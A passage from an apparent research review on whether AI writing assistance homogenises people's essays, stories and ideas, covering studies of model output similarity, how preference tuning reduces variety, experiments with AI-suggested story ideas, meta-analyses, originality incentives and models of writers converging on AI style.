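This is good evidence that the model's text caused most of the effect, but it doesn't fully show that people's own ideas stayed as varied as before. The comparison of wording includes essays written without a model, but the comparison of ideas covers only the two AI groups, because the points left after removing the model's share aren't comparable with a complete essay. A writer might also reject a suggestion but make the same argument in her own words, and the method would credit the idea to her. If InstructGPT had often influenced people this way, the points credited to them should have been more alike than those credited to people using GPT-3, and they weren't. Each person took part in at most three sessions, so months of use could have different effects.

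### Do current models still repeat themselves?

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are now very old, and the best-known study of later models is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and success, two models from the Qwen family gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

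These similarities overstate the problem, since two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues, who made that criticism, still found repetition within models, with an average similarity of 0.805 within each of 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also labelled the content directly, which is more informative, and found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river.

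People may be fond of that metaphor too, so we need a comparison with human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers, but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a comparison by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after accounting for differences in structure.

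In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied passages that people had highlighted on a website run by the researchers' own company, without following a researcher's instructions. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance. In a typical document, where each reader or model picks 14 of 70 sentences, two readers shared about four picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, shared nearly nine. Much of this overlap arises because people and models both favour sentences in certain positions. After correcting for position and length, the readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected and the two models 2.8 more. That pair of models is unusually close, and a typical pair shared about 1.3 more than expected. Pairs of models from 2026 also overlapped more than pairs from 2024.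 A tendency to find the same points important could easily carry over to essays, although picking sentences is a different task from writing.

Whether models are becoming more alike in their writing depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models using 25 measures. The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two answers from the same model, 0.18 between answers from different models and 0.90 between randomly paired answers, most of them to different requests. Switching models therefore added little variety in overall meaning. The models differed much more in wording, length and how they opened and closed their answers.

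Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21 measures. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by matching individual sentences. The sentence measure tracked human ratings of similarity in meaning more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42 for embeddings. Most of these models are small, so the strongest assistants may behave differently. For people who all use the same assistant, the growing similarity among a single model's answers matters most.

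### Is feedback tuning the cause?

Padmakumar and He suggested that feedback tuning made InstructGPT's text less varied. This fits their results, but the two models differed in other ways too. Their version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-003, came from a newer base model than their GPT-3 and had also been trained on example answers.

Developers now usually train a chat model in several stages after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths problems.

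Preference tuning can reduce variety even when raters are nearly evenly split. It usually rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of this training gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before tuning, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer A. In the standard method, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, $\ln(0.6/0.4)$. The odds that the tuned model gives A rather than B are then $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, that is about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this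 result.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters also tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A conventional argument can therefore start out more probable than its alternatives, and tuning can make it more probable still.

Experiments disagree about how much of the loss happens at this stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the amount lost at each stage depends on the training data. They studied versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published it at each stage of training, and measured variety as the average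 embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% in preference tuning. The ordinary chat version lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in preference tuning. Both kept little more than a third of the original variety.

So a model can lose most of its variety before it is trained on any preference data. Feedback tuning may still have contributed indirectly, because the example answers for the reasoning version came from two other models that had already been through later training stages. Some of Olmo's lack of variety may come from imitating them.

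Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the cause lies even earlier, in the original training on text. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still had a dominant comparison for four of the five topics. They then added a single example that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't learn the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time used a river. Teaching the model an implausible metaphor took five to seven copies of it.

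Fortier and colleagues' most striking result involved no fine-tuning. When base models completed a sentence that began a metaphor about time, their comparisons varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the same text was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. This suggests that base models have already learned what a typical assistant's answer looks like, perhaps partly from chatbot text in their training data. It may also help explain the 2023 essays, since GPT-3 was continuing a person's draft and nothing prompted it to write like an assistant. However, Fortier and colleagues tested only small base models, and only on metaphors.

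Preference tuning still seems to make models' answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning, and then to 0.164. Padmakumar and He's explanation therefore holds in part. Feedback tuning makes models' text more alike, but so does training on a narrow set of example answers, and some of the favourite answers were there from the start.

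### Training models to be more varied

Going back to base models would restore variety, but some of that variety is bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. On stories, an AI judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time, but it preferred the fully trained versions to the base model more than 97% of the time. Quality was less of a problem in the 2023 experiment, where people accepted GPT-3's suggestions as often as InstructGPT's and the finished essays received similar ratings.

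Other methods try to keep the quality while losing less variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the penalty in preference tuning into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the example with two answers, with a weight of 1 on variety, the model would give answer A 60% of the time, in line with the raters, instead of 98%. The paper reports more varied stories with no loss of quality.

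Developers can also change the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that deliberately keeps rare but good answers when selecting preference data, another that trains on many valid answers, and a third that gives extra reward for novelty and surprise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuning can move variety towards a chosen target, raising it in some models and lowering it in others that start out too varied. Fortier and colleagues' sandwich suggests that adding a few unusual examples won't be enough.

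These results concern text that models write by themselves. In the 2023 experiment, the model's less varied suggestions made the essays less varied too, so more varied suggestions would probably help. But people choose which suggestions to accept, and if most of them pick the safest of five, more variety among the five would help less than the tests on models indicate.

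## Short stories written from AI-generated ideas

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the extra repetition was in the text the model wrote. Texts might also become more alike when people write every sentence themselves and AI only suggests what to write about. Doshi and Hauser tested this with very short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024).

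### The experiment and the ratings

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the UK to write a story of exactly eight sentences for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer a setting (the open seas, a jungle or another planet) and a level of help. Ninety-five writers had no AI, 100 could request one story idea, and 98 could request up to five. GPT-4 wrote each idea as a three-sentence summary, and the software stopped writers from pasting it into their story. Nobody earned a bonus for a good or original story.

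Most writers used the button (82 of those offered one idea and 93 of those offered five). Those offered five asked for 2.55 on average. The main comparison includes everyone who had the offer, whether or not they used it, so writers' own choices can't bias the result as they could in Li and colleagues' study.

Another 600 people each rated six stories on nine-point scales before learning whether the writers had used AI. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covers how well the story suited the audience, whether it could become a book and whether a publisher might want that book. The table shows how these scores differed from those of stories written without AI, and all the differences are statistically significant.

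| Measure | Offered one idea | Offered up to five |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Enjoyable | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Has a surprising twist | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

These gains are modest. The percentages imply that stories written without AI scored about 3.8 for novelty, so even the stories by writers offered five ideas averaged below the middle of the scale. The writers seem not to have noticed any benefit, since those with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than those without rated theirs.

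Less creative writers gained the most. Before the task, each writer had listed ten words as different from each other as possible, a standard test of creativity. Among low scorers, the offer of five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers found the stories up to 22.6% more enjoyable. High scorers' stories were already good and barely changed. The offer roughly closed the gap between the two groups, but Doshi and Hauser found no sign that it improved the best stories.

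### What a rise of 0.56 standard deviations means

Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group by taking the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the other stories, then multiplying by 100. Offering writers one AI-generated idea raised the score by 0.87 points, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores normally vary.

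Liu and Shu express the rise in standard deviations, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. They divide it by the standard deviation among the stories written without AI:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with one idea} - \text{mean without AI}}{\text{standard deviation without AI}} = 0.56$$

One standard deviation is therefore about 1.56 points. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average story in the one-idea group is closer to the centre of its group than 71% of the stories written without AI are to theirs. On the same assumptions, a random story from the one-idea group will be more typical of its group than a random story written without AI is of its own about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Liu and Shu got a smaller effect, 0.29 to 0.50, when they re-measured the same stories with three other embedding models.

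The figure is also slightly too low as a measure of the effect of seeing an idea, because 18 of the 100 writers never asked for one. If the offer alone didn't change their stories, the effect on the other 82 was 0.56 / 0.82, or about 0.68 standard deviations.

Stories can therefore become more alike even when writers don't paste in AI text. A writer could have retyped the three-sentence idea, but it wouldn't have filled an eight-sentence story. Writers did follow the ideas they saw. Stories written without AI averaged 82.9 for similarity when Doshi and Hauser compared them with AI ideas on the same topic. Stories in the one-idea group scored 4.3 points higher for similarity to an AI idea.

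Following AI ideas makes stories more alike only if the ideas resemble each other. They probably did here, because everyone with the same setting sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence request and couldn't change it. The kind of assistant can matter too. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* that two specialised assistants preserved more variety of ideas than a single general one.

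The stories' similarity rose slightly less when writers had five AI-generated ideas than when they had one, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Usefulness was significantly higher with five ideas. So the experiment gives no reason to think that each gain in quality reduces variety by a fixed amount.

### Each writer gains, but does everyone lose?

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-inspired stories have a reason to use AI more, and their stories become more alike as they do.

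This is a true social dilemma only if readers who tire of similar stories give lower ratings to all short stories, not just AI-inspired ones. Suppose an AI idea raises a story's rating by 0.3 points, and tired readers deduct up to 0.5 points, in proportion to the share of writers using AI. If they deduct points only from AI-inspired stories, using AI improves a writer's rating until 60% of writers do it. Above that share, a writer does better without AI, so the problem limits itself. If readers deduct points from every story, each writer still gains 0.3 points by using AI, so everyone uses it and all ratings end up 0.2 points lower than before AI.

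We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to the truth. Each reader saw six randomly chosen stories, and Doshi and Hauser didn't vary how many of the six came from writers who had access to AI. Someone who had already read fifty AI-inspired sea adventures might have rated the next one as much less novel. The incentive also depends on feedback and rewards. These writers didn't notice that their stories had improved, and Jo and Raghavan found that paying people for originality made AI-assisted writing more varied.

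How much similarity between stories matters to a reader depends on how much they read. A parent who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if ten thousand other parents get a similar one, and benefits if it is more enjoyable. Someone who reads stories every day is more likely to get bored, though some readers like familiar forms. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), human-written science fiction had an average similarity of 0.653 and mysteries 0.647, compared with 0.635 for prize-nominated fiction. These small differences suggest that popular genres can be at least as uniform as literary fiction. AI-written texts in the same three categories were less alike than the human ones, at 0.580 to 0.610, so AI fiction isn't always more uniform.

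If AI ideas mainly improve weaker stories, the average submission gets better but the best ones don't, so an editor who prints only the best few from a large pile gains little. Sameness matters more when she has to fill an anthology with twenty sea stories that don't repeat each other. The best-known problem AI has caused for a fiction magazine was the volume of submissions. Tech Brew (2024) reports that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed submissions in 2023 after a flood of AI-generated entries. The same number of very varied entries would have overwhelmed the editors just as badly.

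A company looking for one new product might accept less variety to get better ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds that customers were more willing to buy products based on AI-generated ideas than on human ones, although the AI ideas were more alike. Having AI rephrase the human ideas made no meaningful difference, so the advantage didn't come from better wording. The lack of variety is a bigger problem if the company wants many different products or if its competitors use the same model.

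*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) and *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) both argue that a society needs varied ideas for innovation, because later writers and inventors build on them. This is plausible, but the average similarity between stories is a poor measure of what later writers lose. If 900 of 1,000 stories became nearly identical and the other 100 stayed unusual, average similarity would rise sharply, but later writers would still have 100 unusual stories to draw on. If only the ten most unusual stories disappeared, the average would hardly change, but the loss might be greater. About a hundred eight-sentence stories per group can't show whether rare ideas are disappearing.

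### Lists of ideas and metaphors

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) examined ideas alone, without stories. It analysed the ideas that 33 people listed for problems such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Each person worked on two problems with ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with vague prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

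With ChatGPT, people produced about one more idea per problem than with the cards, but their ideas lay closer to the average of everyone's ideas (d = 0.47, p = 0.038). Each person's list was about as varied with either tool. This suggests that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas but didn't limit each person to one line of thought. Everyone with the cards drew from the same small deck, but they had to work out how a card applied to a stuffed toy, which left more room for their own ideas.

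Participants also gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used ChatGPT and 64% when they used the cards. The question was about credit for ideas, so the answers don't show whether participants would take responsibility for a mistake. The study is small, and because nobody worked without a tool, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced variety or the cards increased it.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates ideas from wording more cleanly. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors with short explanations. Some wrote alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and others thought of the metaphor themselves and used AI only for the explanation. The table shows how similar metaphors were, on average, to the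 centre of their group.

| Writers | Alone | AI metaphor and explanation | Own metaphor, AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI-supplied metaphors made the collection significantly less varied, while AI help with the explanation alone did not. Dong and Yakura found that both kinds of help made the texts more alike when they measured metaphors and explanations together. People can therefore keep their own ideas and still end up with similar wording. As in the story experiment, readers gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had received AI ideas.

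Dong and Yakura also say that AI ideas erased the greater variety in non-native speakers' stories. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.284) and may be due to chance.

Another story experiment, in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), varied how much of the creative work people left to AI. When people had no part in the planning, the stories became more alike in genre. Some of this similarity may come from how it was measured. GPT-4o assigned each story one or more of nine genres, and the average number per story rose from 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the group that left the most creative work to AI. Stories with more genres share more of them by chance. If genres were assigned at random, two stories with three genres each would share one on average, and two stories with four each would share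 about 1.8.

### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by converting each to standard deviations. One by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it (0.27 standard deviations) but less varied work (−0.86). The large difference in variety supports Doshi and Hauser's argument, but the estimate combines only six results from four studies, and two of the six come from their own experiment. Without one outlier, the estimate is −0.66.

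The individual gain is also less certain for writing than the headline result suggests. Holzner and colleagues estimate a gain of only 0.05 for creative writing (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.51). Non-experts benefited clearly, while academics and business people did not. This fits Doshi and Hauser's study, in which the weaker writers gained most.

A larger meta-analysis, de Rooij and Biskjaer's (2026) *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a smaller loss of variety, 0.33 standard deviations. In the comparison of two randomly chosen stories, that would mean 59% instead of the 65% in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The meta-analysis is probably the better guide to the typical effect, though the size clearly varies with the task.

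Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies suggest that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this evidence preliminary.

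This meta-analysis included only studies that compared people using AI with people working alone, so its result doesn't show whether AI makes ideas more alike than other sources of inspiration do, such as a colleague's suggestions.

### When AI ideas made a group more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, made that comparison and found the opposite effect. They asked 844 volunteers to suggest creative uses for objects such as a tyre. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the control group, all the examples came from humans, mostly the people who had just answered. Other groups also saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without an AI label. The researchers restarted each chain of answers after 20 responses.

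Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than the control group, whether or not the AI ideas were labeled. Seeing only a few had little or no effect. Individual ideas did not differ in creativity between groups, as scored by an automated model.

In the control group, people copied or adapted the ideas they saw, and the next people in the chain saw the results. The average distance between ideas fell by about 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or roughly seven points over a full chain. When many AI ideas were included, the distance stayed about level or rose slightly. This may be because ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chain and kept interrupting the group's drift towards a few favourites.

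This is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's result. Their comparison group saw no examples, while everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw other people's ideas. AI ideas could easily be less varied than those of people thinking separately but more varied than those of people who keep copying each other. Neither experiment included all three situations, so this explanation still needs a direct test. Another difference is that Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers saw AI ideas without asking for them, while Doshi and Hauser's writers chose to request help with their own story.

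The effect of an AI idea therefore depends on what it replaces. Ideas from ChatGPT may add variety to a brainstorming group that keeps repeating itself. But if each member asks ChatGPT for an idea before thinking of one themselves, the members are more likely to start with similar ideas.

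## Different assistants, prompts and incentives

In most of the experiments so far, everyone received the same kind of help from the same model, and few writers had a reason to make their text stand out. These conditions, rather than AI help itself, may have made their texts more alike. Four studies from 2026 examine what happens under other conditions. Two are experiments with people, one on using two assistants instead of one and one on rewarding originality. In the third, an AI model revised existing student essays under different prompts, without the students' involvement. The fourth uses equations and simulated writers to study personalised models.

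### Two assistants instead of one

Kumar and colleagues asked people to write one argumentative and one creative essay of 200 to 300 words, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had one general assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and some had both models at once in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The assistants commented on the text as it developed, in messages of at most 50 words, which is much less help than a full draft.

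The researchers recruited 419 people but could use the essays of only 247. The others failed an attention check or wrote too little, and some were probably bots.

| Measure | Alone | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay quality compared with writing alone (scale of 1 to 5) | | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas across writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Both gains in quality are significant, but they do not differ significantly from each other. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and may favour those shaped by its own suggestions, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample of 83 essays.

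To compare ideas, the researchers had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. Ideas were more alike with one assistant than without AI (p = 0.033), while two assistants made no detectable difference (p = 0.95). The paper's claim that two assistants preserved more variety than one is plausible but unproven, because the direct comparison between them gave p = 0.065, and the differences are tiny.

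In the group with one assistant, some members used Claude and others used ChatGPT. Their ideas still became more alike, so having different people use different companies' models may not be enough to keep ideas varied. This fits the earlier finding that switching models adds little variety in overall meaning. The separate roles may have mattered more, but the experiment didn't test this because no group had one model play both roles.

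More people also felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and they found two less helpful. One participant said the suggestions that kept popping up made them feel "less focused and less sure about my direction". But people with one assistant were the least confident that they could write well without help, while those with two were closer to the people who had written alone.

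### What the prompt asks for

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays, on car-free cities or the US electoral college, under three prompts. The first simply asked it to improve the essay. The second asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. The third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from the assignment alone.

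GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on five structural features and overall quality. The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed compared with the students' original essays. A negative number means the scores moved closer together. The bottom row and the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite" | AI alone |
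|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (links within and between paragraphs) | −78% | −68% | −69% | −59% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% | −95% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% | +68% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% | +29% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% | −19% |
| Overall quality | −12% | −45% | −35% | −24% |

Scores for cohesion, originality of structure and overall quality converged under all three prompts. Scores for viewpoints spread out. Scores for movement between abstract and concrete spread out in the essays about cars but converged slightly in those about the electoral college. Scores for depth of argument converged under the two vague prompts and spread out under the specific one.

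Some of this convergence is welcome, because few teachers would miss the variety that came from badly connected paragraphs. When the researchers divided the original essays into thirds by cohesion, the groups averaged 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. After the "improve" prompt, all three averaged between 4.07 and 4.12.

The result for originality is more worrying, because the average score of the 34 essays with the most original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05. Part of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since a group picked for its high scores will include some essays that GPT-5 had scored too high. Most students had used a very conventional structure at first, and the average for all essays rose from 1.51 to 1.74.

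Inoshita and colleagues conclude from the result for depth that a specific prompt can turn homogenisation into its opposite. This goes too far, because a spread of scores is not the same as variety of content. Essays that make the same argument can get different scores for depth. If hundreds of students ask for counterarguments, the AI could give many of them the same one, and the scores for depth wouldn't show this.

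The paper's explanation for the extra spread in depth is that specific instructions make the AI respond more closely to each student's essay. But essays that AI wrote alone, with no student text to work from, varied in depth almost as much as those revised under the specific prompt. The extra spread therefore need not reflect differences between students.

Real students might also reject many of the changes. For a similar reason, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), in which one model rewrote a whole collection of research abstracts, treats its results as an upper bound. Some researchers don't use AI for writing, and those who do probably don't have it rewrite entire abstracts.

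### Paying for originality

Jo and Raghavan tested whether people use AI differently when they have a reason to stand out. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. The researchers randomly decided who could use a chat assistant based on GPT-5 mini and what would earn a bonus.

Half the writers in each experiment expected only the most original texts, at most the top quarter, to earn a bonus. The other half expected a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality, however many people met it. For stories, this meant good organisation and correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. For pitches, it meant accurate information and clear writing. In fact, everyone received the same small bonus after they had finished writing.

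The reward made a clear difference to the pitches. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality on six of the seven embedding measures. On one widely used measure, AI raised the average similarity between pitches by 0.117 with the quality reward but only 0.030 with the originality reward. The originality reward therefore removed

$$1 - \frac{0.030}{0.117} \approx 74\%$$

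of the homogenising effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 109%. On two measures designed to capture style, the estimates were only 8% and 28%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The reward may have done more for the variety of what people said than for how they said it.

For stories, the effect was in the same direction on most of the seven measures, but it was not significant at the 5% level on any of them. The groups had only 50 people each, half as many as for the pitches. Story writers had also first spent up to five minutes planning without AI, which may have helped them keep some of their own ideas under either reward.

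The originality reward seems to have worked mainly by changing what people did with the AI's text. The first drafts they received were nearly as similar to one another under both rewards, and much more similar than pitches by people working alone. The finished pitches kept 68% of this extra similarity when writers were rewarded for quality and 19% when they were rewarded for originality. For the typical writer rewarded for quality, 87% of the three-word sequences in the final pitch came from the AI, compared with 67% for the typical writer rewarded for originality.

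More elaborate prompting seems to have helped less. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts than those rewarded for quality, but the variety of their stories didn't increase to match. Many of the AI's story drafts had the same kind of opening, such as the narrator waking up somewhere. Writers who kept little of the AI's text produced stories about as varied as those of people who wrote without AI. This comparison wasn't randomised, though, and inventive people may be more likely both to reject AI text and to write unusual stories.

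In both experiments, the writers who kept more AI text also reported more experience writing with AI, so experience didn't seem to teach people to avoid the problem.

Rewarding originality modestly lowered the pitches' technical quality, as scored by another AI model. Among pitches with the same quality score, those written under the originality reward were still more varied, so the variety didn't come only from worse writing.

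The two rewards differed in more than originality. One was a competition with few winners, and the other was more like a school grade. The standard for pitches also favoured including the camera's listed features, which could make pitches more alike even without AI. For people writing alone, however, the choice of reward made almost no difference on the measure behind the 74% estimate, and it made a significant difference on only three of the seven measures. An applicant competing for a college place is like the writers rewarded for originality, while an employee who has to write a clear routine report has much less reason to rewrite the AI's draft.

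### When writers and models adapt to each other

These experiments each lasted a single session. Over several years, people may pick up habits from AI text, and developers may train new models on what those people write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this loop with equations. They treat a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as how often she chooses each of several ways to express a contrast. In each round, the writer uses the AI and her style changes:

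$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\left[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q_i^t\right]$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the style of writer $i$ after $t$ rounds, $r_i$ is the style she prefers, which never changes, and $q_i^t$ is the style of the AI model she uses. The number $\alpha_i$ sets how quickly her writing changes, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly she conforms to the AI. Both lie between 0 and 1. The AI model can then learn from what people have written:

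$$q_i^{t+1} = \beta\,q_i^t + (1-\beta)\left[\rho\,p_i^{t+1} + (1-\rho)\,\bar{p}^{\,t+1}\right]$$

The number $\beta$ is the weight on the model's old style, $\bar{p}^{\,t+1}$ is the average style of all the writers, and $\rho$ is the degree of personalisation. All the models start the same. If $\beta = 1$, they never change. If $\rho = 0$, everyone continues to share one model, and if $\rho = 1$, each model learns only from its own user.

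Suppose Ana uses "however" for 80% of her contrasts and "but" for the rest, while Ben uses "however" for 20%. These are also their preferred styles. The AI starts at 90%, and both writers have $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. In the first round, Ben is drawn towards $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 90 = 76\%$. He moves halfway there, from 20% to 48%. Ana is drawn towards 88% and moves from 80% to 84%. The table continues the calculation, with $\beta = 0.5$ for the models that learn. Each cell gives Ana's percentage and then Ben's.

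| Type of model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Long run | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never changes | 80, 20 | 84, 48 | 86, 62 | 88, 76 | 12 |
| Shared, learns from both writers | 80, 20 | 84, 48 | 81, 57 | 56, 44 | 12 |
| Personalised, $\rho = 0.75$ | 80, 20 | 84, 48 | 84, 55 | 65, 35 | 30 |

A shared model reduces the gap between writers from 60 points to 12, whether or not it learns from them. If it does learn, they converge on a style between their own preferences instead of near the AI's original 90%. With a personalised model, a gap of 30 points remains.

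The general rule is simple if everyone conforms equally. With a shared model, the final difference between two writers is $(1-\lambda)$ times the difference between their preferred styles. A shared model therefore leaves little variety when $\lambda$ is close to 1, and none when it equals 1. With personalised models, the multiplier is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

which is larger whenever there is some personalisation and some pressure to conform. If people conform to different degrees, a shared model that learns from them can also leave less variety than one that never changes. This happened in simulations with 100 artificial writers. When the models could learn, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 1 raised the final diversity score from 0.057 to 0.171, almost back to the starting value of about 0.175. Thejaswi and colleagues generated the writers' styles and their tendency to conform at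 random, so these numbers are not forecasts.

The success of full personalisation depends largely on the assumption that a writer's preferred style never changes. A model that learns only from Ana will eventually write the way she prefers, but years of reading AI text might change what she prefers. Suppose Ana and Ben have no fixed preferences, so that $\lambda = 1$, and each model learns only from its own user. With the other numbers unchanged, they end up 20 points apart instead of 60, because both writers move towards the AI's initial style before their models have learned how they write. Starting a personal model from examples of the user's earlier writing would reduce this problem.

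The equations also describe wording, not ideas. Two people with perfectly personalised assistants could receive the same argument, each in their own voice.

### Why people might conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. Each writer weighs the benefit of fitting in, $b$, against the cost of abandoning her own style, $c$, and the value of standing out from other writers, $\theta$. If everyone has the same weights and writers differ from the AI's style in unrelated ways, each one does best by choosing

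$$\lambda = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}$$

when $b$ is greater than $\theta$, and otherwise by not conforming at all. With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, every writer moves halfway towards the AI's style.

The writers as a group would be better off if none of them moved toward the AI's style. When Ana adopts it, Ben also finds it harder to stand out from her, but she has no reason to take that into account. If $\theta$ rises to 2, neither conforms. Jo and Raghavan likewise found that a reward for originality led people to keep less AI text. Some convergence is harmless, because if nobody values standing out ($\theta = 0$), the writers' own choices are best for the group.

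### Personalisation with real users

In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an email assistant that saves people's preferences and reuses them in later messages. The idea came partly from interviews with users of existing tools. One user always replaced the AI's "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting and wished the software would remember.

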